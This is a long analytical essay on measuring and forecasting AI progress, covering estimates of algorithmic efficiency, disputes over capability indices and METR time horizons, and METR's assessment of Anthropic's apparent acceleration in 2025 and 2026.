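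Other estimates differ even more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a range of about 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year across published work and attributes this to a shortage of good data. Some of the spread comes from measuring different things. The post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* looks at how fast the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Developers who are catching up can train on a stronger model's answers, an option the first developer to reach that capability didn't have. One commenter thought the post's figures were too high but considered threefold a year too low.

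### Gains that appear only at large scale

The formula with a single k assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Ho and colleagues made this assumption because they had too little data to test it. An earlier study led by Ho, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had allowed the benefit to vary with scale and found that scale made a negligible difference. That study estimated that methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

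Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce that gain by experiment. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested gave less than a tenfold gain. With others from the literature included, the total was still below a hundredfold at small scales.

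Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as compute grows. One is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the LSTM. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites an advantage over the LSTM of about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate this advantage to roughly 77-fold at 2017 compute levels. At 2023 levels, they can explain a total gain of 3,360-fold. The transformer and a better balance between model size and data account for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale.

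One study uses historical data, in which compute and methods improved together, so it is hard to tell which one produced a gain. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues avoid that problem, but their largest model had only 29 million parameters, and they got their figure for 2023 by extending a trend far beyond what they tested. Their experiments are good evidence that scale matters, but much weaker evidence of how much it matters.

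Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how this could mislead a forecaster:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, A, is 10 and its training compute, T, is 4, which gives a capability of 16. Doubling A would leave capability at 16, because the laboratory lacks the compute to benefit from better algorithms. Doubling T instead would raise capability to 64. The usual estimate of software efficiency, capability divided by compute, would then double from 4 to 8 even though the algorithms had not improved. These gains would not occur if AI did the research while the stock of chips stayed fixed.

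In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) thinks the distortion is small in practice because companies probably compare new methods with recent ones. In Davidson's invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The old methods would need 10^26 operations to match the 2026 model, which suggests a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, the company trains a model with the new methods and only 10^25 operations. The old methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller-scale model, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

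Even in this example, the growth rate falls by about a quarter when measured in logarithms. That could change the result in a close case such as the AI Futures Project's. Davidson is guessing at how companies make the comparison. Studies that span a decade are more sensitive to the choice of measure, because compute grew enormously between their first and last models.

### When the compute estimate is wrong

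Subtraction also requires knowing how much compute went into each model, and developers usually keep that secret. By the definition of effective compute,

growth in software efficiency = growth in effective compute / growth in training compute

Suppose effective compute grows 24-fold a year. If outsiders believe that training compute grows 4-fold, they will conclude that software efficiency grows 6-fold. If training compute actually grows only 2-fold, the correct figure is 12-fold. These numbers are realistic. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 points a year on their scale, which at their average k means that effective compute grew about 26-fold a year.

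If outsiders overestimate every model's training compute by the same factor, they still get its growth rate right. An overestimate that grows over time makes them overstate compute growth and understate software progress. For example, if it goes from nothing to twofold over two years, training compute has grown more slowly than they think by a factor of √2 a year, and an estimate of 6-fold software progress a year should be about 8.5-fold.

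A constant error does distort comparisons between developers. In Ho and colleagues' formula, a twofold overestimate of a model's compute lowers its estimated software quality, b, by 0.168 × ln 2, or about 0.12. Software quality rises by that much in about five months, so the developer's methods would seem about five months less advanced than they are.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Claude

In December 2026, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high. According to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, he said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far fewer. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish attributed much of the recent gain in capability to better algorithms.

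backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform* that the limit covers all stages of training. Another reader points out in a reply that "most" allows for exceptions, so the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The statement is therefore firm evidence about many Claude models but may not apply to the ones that matter most for the frontier.

It also concerns how much compute the models used, not how fast it grew. Suppose outsiders had estimated 10^26 operations for a 2025 model and 4 × 10^26 for its 2026 successor, but the successor actually used 10^26. The correction to software efficiency then depends on how wrong the 2025 estimate was. The table again assumes that effective compute grew 24-fold.

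| Overestimate for the 2025 model | True compute in 2025 | True growth in compute | Growth in software efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | 1.25 × 10^25 | 8-fold | 3-fold |
| 4-fold | 2.5 × 10^25 | 4-fold | 6-fold |
| 2-fold | 5 × 10^25 | 2-fold | 12-fold |
| None | 10^26 | None | 24-fold |

Anthropic hasn't published the figures needed to tell which row applies. In early 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, but training compute could have stayed flat or risen a lot between the two years and still been below that limit.

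Kaplan also claims that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. Measured in logarithms, software accounts for 56% of the growth if it improved 6-fold and 78% if it improved 12-fold. "Dominated" fits 78% better, but it is too vague to exclude 56%. A forecaster who started from 6-fold should therefore raise the estimate for Anthropic somewhat and widen the range. The forecaster should not apply the same correction to other developers, because McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains its models more efficiently than its rivals do.

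A developer's total spending on compute isn't enough to estimate how much compute it used to train each model. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's spending has grown about 4-fold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But the company also needs chips for experiments and for serving its customers, so its spending could quadruple while the compute used to train each new model barely rose.

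### From computing power back to data

We could learn little about sample efficiency from even a perfect estimate of software efficiency. Pretraining compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters (those the model uses for each token) multiplied by the number of tokens, so a developer can save the same amount of compute in very different ways. Each change in these invented examples cuts compute by a factor of six without changing capability.

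| Change | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 120 billion | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10^24 | |
| Same size, less text | 120 billion | 1.7 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | One-sixth |
| Smaller model, same text | 20 billion | 10 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | The same |
| Much smaller model, more text | 5 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | Four times as much |

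A real example of the last row is the better balance between model size and data, which Gundlach and colleagues count among the main sources of progress. It came from training smaller models on more text, which saved compute by using more data. Mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each token, save compute without necessarily saving data.

Better data can also reduce the compute needed for the final training run, whether a developer pays experts to write examples or generates them with another model. The subtraction method attributes this saving to software and doesn't count the money or compute spent on making the examples. A forecaster who mistook the saving for better learning would expect it to carry over to research, where good examples are scarce.

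Pretraining loss, which OpenAI and Anthropic have now both published, isn't enough to estimate sample efficiency either. Loss can fall because a model read more text, because it was larger or because it learned more from each token. It also doesn't reflect later training. According to IT之家, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss, but their scores on Anthropic's capabilities index rose from 130 to 133 and then 140. If the companies also published the number of distinct tokens used to reach each point on their loss curves, outsiders could begin to estimate sample efficiency in pretraining. For later training, outsiders would need the number of tasks and attempts.

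Anyone with access to a model can test its sample efficiency in use. A tester could invent a game or a small programming language, give the model 1, 10 and then 100 worked examples, and record how quickly its score rises. Repeating this with successive models would give a trend without any figures from the developers. The tasks would have to be new each time, or a model might already know them from training. They would also have to give slow and noisy feedback to be informative about research, which would make the test take far longer to run.

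Until such a trend exists, a forecaster should treat sample efficiency as a separate unknown. The AI Futures Model's assumption that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms may be right, but a sixfold or even twelvefold yearly gain in software efficiency is not evidence for it. A forecaster can test how much the result depends on this assumption by running the forecast again with sample efficiency held at its present level, so that AI's taste improves only as fast as new experimental results come in.

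## Checking whether a capability score can show acceleration

Estimates of software efficiency and the acceleration factor, which divides a recent rate of progress by an earlier one, both start from how quickly a capability score has risen. Both assume that a point gained by a strong model represents as much improvement as a point gained by a weak one. Statisticians call a scale with this property an interval scale. The Celsius scale is one, because the step from 10 to 20 degrees is as large as the step from 20 to 30. Exam marks usually don't form an interval scale, since the last ten marks may take far more learning than the first ten.

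In August 2026, Gregory Lewis argued that no current measure of AI capability is an interval scale. Benchmark scores, capabilities indices and time horizons mostly rank models correctly, but Lewis thinks they can't show how much better one model is than another, and so can't show that progress has become twice as fast.

### One series on three scales

Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, and each scores 5 points higher than the last on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that 5 points on the ECI double a model's 80% time horizon. The table applies that rule, starting with a one-hour horizon for the first model. The last column gives invented scores on a benchmark where the third model scores 50%.

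| Release | Index | 80% time horizon | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 130 | 1 hour | 12% |
| 2nd | 135 | 2 hours | 27% |
| 3rd | 140 | 4 hours | 50% |
| 4th | 145 | 8 hours | 73% |
| 5th | 150 | 16 hours | 88% |

All three columns rank the same five models in the same order. Progress is steady on the index, but in hours the last step is eight times as large as the first. Gains in the benchmark score grow, then shrink as the score approaches 100%.

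A change of scale affects the acceleration factor like this:

measured factor = true factor × (late stretch / early stretch)

Stretch is the number of points on the scale that correspond to a fixed real gain. Changing the scale's zero or unit doesn't affect the measured speed-up, because the ratio of the stretch for recent models to the stretch for older ones stays the same. Taking logarithms changes that ratio. If recent models get 1.4 times as many ECI points as older ones for the same real gain, the 90% speed-up that Epoch AI found in 2024 was really 36%.

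### Where the index gets its intervals

Models take different sets of benchmarks, so Epoch AI can't simply average their scores. It assumes that

expected score = σ(a × (C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's sharpness, or how strongly it separates models whose capability is close to D. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. Software finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores together. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the scale's two reference points as 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

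The function σ determines the intervals on the capability scale. When a is 1, a rise in score from 27% to 50% counts as one unit of capability, and so does a rise from 73% to 88%. Other S-shaped curves can fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Lewis thinks the choice of curve matters when comparing individual models but hardly changes the long-run trend.

The choice of benchmarks worries Lewis more. The formula lets benchmark curves differ only in difficulty and sharpness, and people design new benchmarks to distinguish between current models. In 2024, reasoning models appeared at roughly the same time as many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If those tests gave reasoning more weight in the index, models that reason well would rise faster on it even if progress across all skills was steady. Lewis found that benchmarks released since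 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as sharp as older ones. This is consistent with a shift towards reasoning, but new tests could be sharper for other reasons, and the 1.5 figure doesn't measure how much the index's scale has stretched.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It times people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks. Each model then attempts each task about eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

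chance of success = σ(a × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a person needs and h is the model's 50% horizon. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is shorter by a factor of 4^(1/a). If a is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has an 80% horizon of 3 hours.

This is the index formula with ln h as capability and ln t as difficulty. It improves on the index mainly by measuring a task's difficulty from how long people take to do it, rather than inferring it from the models' scores.

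Lewis objects to measuring capability in hours. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6, so by that measure this one update would be a bigger advance than the whole history of AI up to Opus 4.5. METR's chart avoids this problem by using a logarithmic axis. But the logarithm of the horizon closely follows the share of METR's tasks that a model solves, with each doubling of the horizon corresponding to about six percentage points. Like any benchmark score, it therefore depends on which tasks are in the suite.

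METR's suite combines a set of very short software tasks with sets of longer ones. A long task resembles a chain of short steps that must all succeed. If a model's success rate per step rises from 90% to 95%, its chance of completing 20 steps rises from 12% to 36%. Small differences between models therefore produce larger differences in success rates on longer tasks. Lewis suspects that part of the apparent speed-up in 2024 came from the shift to longer tasks once models could complete the short ones.

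Fitting one curve to both sets also means that changing Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its estimated horizon by about 25%, because the curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

### Tying the scale to money, computing power or hours

The best reply to Lewis is that a forecaster needs only a scale on which each step corresponds to a fixed amount of something that matters to the forecast, not a true scale of capability. For someone who wants to know when AI can finish a month-long project, hours of human work are the right unit, whether or not doubling the hours means a model is "twice as capable". Lewis accepts part of this and considers money the least bad measure.

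In July 2026, METR introduced the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which AI and people achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% speed-up. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best with a speed-up of about 1.5%, while $10,000 of human work would produce about 4%. Because the horizon is measured in dollars, it makes sense to say that one model's is twice another's. But METR considers its figure for human costs very uncertain, and the models started after 78 records, when many of the easier improvements had already been made.

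Models of self-acceleration use effective compute, so they need a capability scale tied to computing power. Two gains are equal on such a scale if the old methods would have needed the same multiple of training compute to achieve them. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 4.5 index points per doubling of software efficiency lets us convert index points to this scale. Combined with the rule of five points per doubling of the horizon, it implies that doubling effective compute makes the 80% horizon about 1.9 times as long.

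That conversion can reveal acceleration only if a doubling of compute adds 4.5 points at the top of the index as well as lower down. A developer could check this by training a series of strong models with the same methods and different amounts of compute. Outsiders have only weaker model families to check it with, such as Meta's LLaMA models.

The time a task takes depends on who does it, so horizons measured in hours depend on whom METR timed. If everyone took three times as long as a specialist, every horizon would be three times too long, but the doubling time would be right. A bias that grows with task length would distort the trend. Suppose measured horizons rise from 1 hour to 32 hours in 20 months, doubling five times, or once every four months. If METR timed more skilled people on the longest tasks, and its usual testers would have needed 64 hours for the 32-hour tasks, the horizon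 really doubled six times, or once every 3.3 months.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, raised this possibility but lacked the data to test it. The other corrections in that analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but had more effect on the horizons themselves. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

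### What longer tasks add

METR can estimate a model's time horizon precisely only if its suite has plenty of tasks that the model fails. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31. A month later, the suite was already nearly too easy for Opus 4.6. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, the model had solved 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks with estimates above eight hours at least once.

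With so few failures, METR could hardly set an upper limit on the horizon. The interval of 5 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at four months per doubling. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. The trend is more certain than any single horizon, because errors that affect all models alike partly cancel when METR compares those models.

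The measure is also easy to move because it depends heavily on a few tasks. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the length range that mattered most for leading models at the time, so solving one or two more raised a model's horizon a lot. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity or machine learning exercises, which developers train on anyway. Adding long tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

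In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added more open-ended work and tasks that they estimate would take people far longer than the original ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the main results as reported by The Information: GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and horizons double roughly every 3.6 months.

METR had earlier estimated a doubling time of about four months for recent models. Going from four months to 3.6 raises yearly growth from 8-fold to 10-fold, but the doublings come only 11% faster. Choices in the analysis can move the doubling time by almost that much, and METR had also changed the tasks, so this drop is weak evidence of acceleration. The drop from the seven-month doubling time that METR first found for the years since 2019 is too large for small changes in method to explain.

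### Tasks that a computer can grade

Another problem, which longer tasks don't solve, is that testers and developers both prefer tasks with answers a computer can check. Much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is trained to favour whatever succeeded. Newsroom America notes that this is harder where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Models therefore improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to measure.

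Suppose a computer can grade half of a laboratory's research tasks. Progress on that half becomes twice as fast, and progress on the rest continues at the same pace. The average acceleration factor is 1.5, but an index in which nine out of ten tasks are gradable would give 1.9. If the other half of the work limits the pace of the whole project, the project's acceleration factor is closer to 1.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin quotes METR's own list of differences between its original tasks and real work. The tasks are scored automatically, involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and seldom penalize mistakes. On the messiest half of the longer tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace skilled workers. However, the 30% figure is from early 2025, and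 a low success rate at one date doesn't show how fast the rate is rising.

The type of task can matter more than its length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a rougher version of the method to other fields. Horizons in mathematics were similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by looking at its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. At four months per doubling, that gap is about two years of progress.

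### Epoch AI's search for a change in pace

In April 2026, Epoch AI looked for acceleration in four metrics: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the data up to a certain date and measured how well each predicted the next six months. It then added another observation and repeated the test.

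For every metric except WeirdML, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well, so the data don't show whether the pace rose once or is still rising, which is the more important question for forecasting takeoff speed.

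A single straight line fitted WeirdML best. With only about a year of data from before reasoning models, the analysis could easily have missed a change in slope. There may also have been less acceleration to find, because WeirdML allows five attempts and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their training on such conditions. Lewis's explanation also fits, because WeirdML is a single benchmark with low sharpness, so the addition of new tests could not have changed its slope.

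The three metrics that accelerated mostly cover programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify. Agreement among these metrics is weaker evidence than three independent results would be, because a shift towards tests that suit reasoning models could have affected all of them. A long-running measure from another field would be more useful than another coding index.

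### Benchmark hours and working hours

Naam found that the gap at 80% success between benchmark horizons and the tasks agents complete at work is 33-fold for OpenAI's agents and 41-fold for Google's. Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because the horizon of OpenAI's agents at work grew much more slowly from June to October than the charts predict.

A constant 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which would delay a forecast by about 18 months at METR's latest pace. A widening gap would be a bigger problem for the forecast, because benchmark growth rates then wouldn't carry over to real research.

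The comparison is inexact because specialists may be up to ten times as fast as the programmers METR timed. A tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to factors of about three and four. The benchmark figures are also extrapolated from ECI scores, so they depend on how many points are assumed to double the horizon. For a model 20 points above those METR tested, the rule of five points per doubling gives a horizon 16 times as long, while six points per doubling gives one 10 times as long.

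The choice of 80% matters even more. The success rates that OpenAI reported for two-to-four-hour and four-to-eight-hour tasks are enough to draw a rough version of METR's curve. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints gives these horizons:

| Success rate | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

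The October figure for 80% matches Naam's estimate for OpenAI. But the same data give a 50% horizon that doubled every five months, not far from METR's 3.6 months. Two points are too few to test the shape of the curve, and the 80% horizons lie well outside the measured range, so the 19-month figure in particular is very rough.

At 50% success, METR's task length for GPT-6 Astra is about 40 hours, 18 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. This comparison assumes that OpenAI's researchers were using a model of similar strength. The gap shrinks to less than twofold if specialists are ten times as fast as METR's testers, but only to sixfold if they are three times as fast.

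Naam's claim that real progress is far slower than it appears in the charts therefore depends mostly on the 80% standard. It may still be partly right. Witkin notes that 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates on METR's tasks, whereas in OpenAI's data the 50% horizon seems to have grown faster. If better data confirm this, agents at work are attempting longer tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones.

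### A checklist for a chart of AI progress

1. Replot the scores on another reasonable scale. If the acceleration disappears, trust it only if the original unit is the one the forecast needs.
2. Work out what one step is worth in compute, money or human time, both for weak models and for the newest ones.
3. Find out when the testers changed the tasks. If the trend bends at the same date, fit it again using only tasks that models attempted both before and after.
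4. Compare the claimed change with the uncertainty of the newest scores, then remove the latest model and see whether the change is still there.
5. Count how many tasks a computer can grade, and compare that share with the share in the work being forecast.
6. Check which models are included. thezvi points out that Anthropic's public models could suggest a single jump, while adding its unreleased ones suggests a faster trend. A fair chart applies the same rule before and after the supposed change.
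7. When two charts disagree, convert both to the same success rate, the same kind of worker and models of the same date before looking for a deeper reason.

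## Explaining a change in the trend: Anthropic in 2025 and 2026

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is a complete worked example of finding a change of pace in a capabilities index and trying to explain it. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help was probably the main reason. The first conclusion has better evidence than the second, so a forecaster should assess them separately.

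### Eleven weeks inside the company

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the data analysis. According to a list quoted by thezvi, METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute in each area, headcounts, and records of which staff had contributed to past progress. Brinsa notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR worked from records and interviews and didn't ask to try the unreleased models.

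Much of the argument depends on three of those unreleased models. The Indian Express gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that their training finished in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. METR could date each model by the day it became available to most Anthropic employees.

A fair comparison needs the same kind of release date for every model. Suppose a company's models usually reach its staff two months before the public. If a chart dates old models by public release and new ones by internal release, 14 months of progress will appear to have taken 12. A gain of 29 points over that period would then look like 29 points a year, when the real pace was about 25.

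### How firm is the 1.9?

METR's main estimate is that scores on the AECI, Anthropic's capabilities index, have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's simpler statement that Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025. On METR's chart, the new trend is about 29 points a year, so the old one was about 15.

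Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. When METR varied its analysis choices, including its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The low end of that range is plausible. For a measured factor of 1.9 to hide a true factor of 1.1, the AECI would have to give recent models about 1.7 times as many points as older ones for the same real gain. Nobody has shown that it does, but there is no fixed unit to check it against. The recent slope also depends on the scores of the strongest models, and Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic's benchmarks increasingly lack questions that are hard for those models.

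When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4, below its own 95% interval. METR gives two possible explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the recent rise is a correction and 1.9 is too high. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, which would make its gains look too small beside theirs and mean that 1.4 is too low.

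Extra data have also moved the estimate upwards. Anthropic's document for its Haiku 5.5 model gave 1.7. METR got 1.9 because it added newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). A steepening trend would produce such a rise, but the change is small next to an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Based on all this and on evidence that isn't public, most of the METR team settled on "around twice" the old rate, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. For a forecaster, 1.3 to 3 is a better range than 1.5 to 2.8 because it makes some allowance for the analysis choices. Someone who has only the public figures and gives equal weight to 1.9 and 1.4 would start at about 1.6.

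### What each explanation predicts

A higher pace could have several causes, and they lead to different forecasts even when they fit the past year equally well.

| Explanation | Anthropic's pace after the change |
|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | High only while compute keeps growing faster than it used to |
| A single jump from a larger model | Back to about 15 points a year |
| A late start on large-scale reasoning training | Steady at about 29 points a year until the method's gains run out |
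| Catching up with rivals | Slower once Anthropic is in front |
| Help from AI | Rising, if each model helps more than the last |

The last row needs a qualification. Help from AI could also produce a steeper line that stays straight, as late reasoning training would, because a laboratory may need more automation every year just to keep its pace. The curve's shape can therefore rule out only some explanations.

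### More computing power

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. This is its firmest causal finding, because it had the company's own figures. Growth in compute contributed to the old pace too, so compute could explain a change in the trend only if its growth rate had changed.

Outsiders can check the finding roughly. If each doubling of effective compute adds 4.5 points, as on Epoch AI's index, the additional 14 points a year would require about 3.1 more doublings, or a factor of 8.6. To account for them, training compute that had been growing 4-fold a year would have had to grow about 35-fold a year. Josh You estimates that Anthropic's total spending on compute was growing about 4-fold a year, so a change of that size would have been very hard to hide. Points on the AECI may not be exactly equivalent to points on Epoch AI's index, but the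 gap between 4-fold and 35-fold growth is too wide for that to matter.

METR's statement is about training, though, and laboratories also use chips for experiments. A sudden increase in experiment compute would speed up the search for better methods without any help from AI. METR treats experiment compute separately when it discusses possible bottlenecks, and the public version of its finding doesn't rule out a faster increase there. The steady growth in total spending is only weak evidence against such an increase, since Anthropic could have moved chips to experiments from other uses.

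### One jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview scored far above the models before it. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* links this jump to leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus line. If so, the faster progress may be temporary, and later models could improve more slowly, though perhaps still faster than before Mythos.

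At 15 points a year, eight months of progress is 10 points and two months is 2.5. Eight months of progress in two would therefore put Mythos Preview about 7.5 points ahead of schedule. Rounding that to 8 leaves 21 of the 29 points that Anthropic gained in a year for steady progress, which is 1.4 times the 15-point annual rate. The table shows how much this ratio depends on the size of the jump.

| One-off jump | Steady progress per year | Acceleration factor | Total gain after three years |
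|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 points | 1.9 | 87 points |
| 4 points | 25 | 1.7 | 79 |
| 8 points | 21 | 1.4 | 71 |
| 14 points | 15 | 1 | 59 |

The first year is the same in all four rows. By the third year, the first row is 16 points ahead of the third row. If 5 points double the time horizon, AI in the first row can complete tasks nine times as long as AI in the third row can.

Distinguishing a one-time jump from a change in slope requires several models from after the jump. If there was only a jump, those models should improve at the old rate. The unreleased models allow this test, and Brinsa reports that the newer ones made a lasting change look more plausible than a one-time jump.

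They don't rule out a mixture. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's chart with both a jump and a change of slope at Mythos, and found that this fits the data quite well. The slope after Mythos was 1.63 times the slope before it, or 1.69 times if the change begins ten weeks later to give staff time to use the new model. Both ratios come from a handful of points. Their baseline is the whole period before Mythos, so any acceleration that began in late 2025 raises the baseline and makes the ratios smaller.

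The jump explanation fits awkwardly with METR's finding on compute, because a larger model normally takes more compute to train. dprkay suggests that the two could be consistent if Mythos Preview was on the long-run compute trend and Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were well below it. A company's scores will jump when it trains a big model after several modest ones, even if the compute in its largest runs grows smoothly.

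The Opus models have lately been improving faster than the Mythos models, at about 35 points a year against 27 to 29. That can't last long, or Opus would overtake the larger Mythos models. dprkay thinks Opus is catching up partly because Anthropic trains it on what Mythos produces. A trend line that mixes the two families would partly reflect this temporary speedup.

An analyst who removes the largest jump only from the recent period will always find less acceleration, because every noisy series has a largest jump. The years before October 2025 had jumps too. Suppose one of them was 4 points. A pace of 15 points a year gives about 24 points over the 19 months from March 2024. Removing the jump leaves 20 points of steady progress, or 12.5 a year, and the acceleration factor is then 21/12.5 = 1.7 rather than 1.4. If the analyst treats both periods the same way, a jump of 8 points explains a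 good deal less of the acceleration than it first seems to.

### Reasoning training that reached Anthropic late

Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index began to rise almost twice as fast in 2024, and the usual explanation was reasoning models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that now includes a comment on METR's assessment, points out that the acceleration happened at one company. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast and overtook the others to become the frontier. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024. Their rate of improvement suddenly increased in late 2025, also roughly two-fold, and this change is visible in Epoch AI's public index without internal data.

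Each company has therefore doubled its speed once, rather than the whole field doubling its speed twice. One explanation, suggested by nostalgebraist, is that Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reasoning training a year after OpenAI did. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, because agents were too weak then.

A combined figure can accelerate when the leader changes, even if no company changes pace. In Todd's example, OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to four-fold a year and Anthropic's about ten-fold. Their combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026, mostly because Anthropic had become a larger part of the total. Charts of the whole frontier have this problem, but METR's main estimate avoids it by comparing Anthropic only with itself.

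nostalgebraist's explanation also accounts for the slow baseline. METR itself warns that Anthropic's growth before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. If that was because the company was late to reasoning training, then 15 points a year is a poor guide to its normal pace. With a normal pace of 18, a gain of 29 gives a factor of 1.6.

Late reasoning training has two problems as a full explanation. First, Anthropic was already getting large gains from later training stages in early 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7 points above its predecessor on the AECI with almost the same pretraining loss. The explanation would therefore require a large increase in the scale of reasoning training after that, which public evidence neither confirms nor rules out. METR's finding on compute doesn't settle this, because a company can move compute from pretraining to reasoning training without increasing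 the total any faster. Second, such a shift has a limit. dprkay notes that reasoning training already seems to take so much of the total that its share may be impossible to double again. The gains should then start to fade, but the unreleased models from the summer and autumn of 2026 show no sign of that.

OpenAI's researchers also have capable agents, so if AI helps a lot at Anthropic, OpenAI should speed up a second time too. Grendel1209 argues from OpenAI's November figures that it hasn't, and that forecasters should therefore trust METR's conclusion less. The argument has force, but it may be premature. OpenAI reports that its median researcher's daily use of AI rose 62% between September and October, and that use at the 90th percentile more than doubled. Help that arrived in October can't have done much for a model released in November. If OpenAI's models are still improving at their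 old pace in mid-2027, after months of heavy use, that would be strong evidence for nostalgebraist's view.

### Catching up, and hiring

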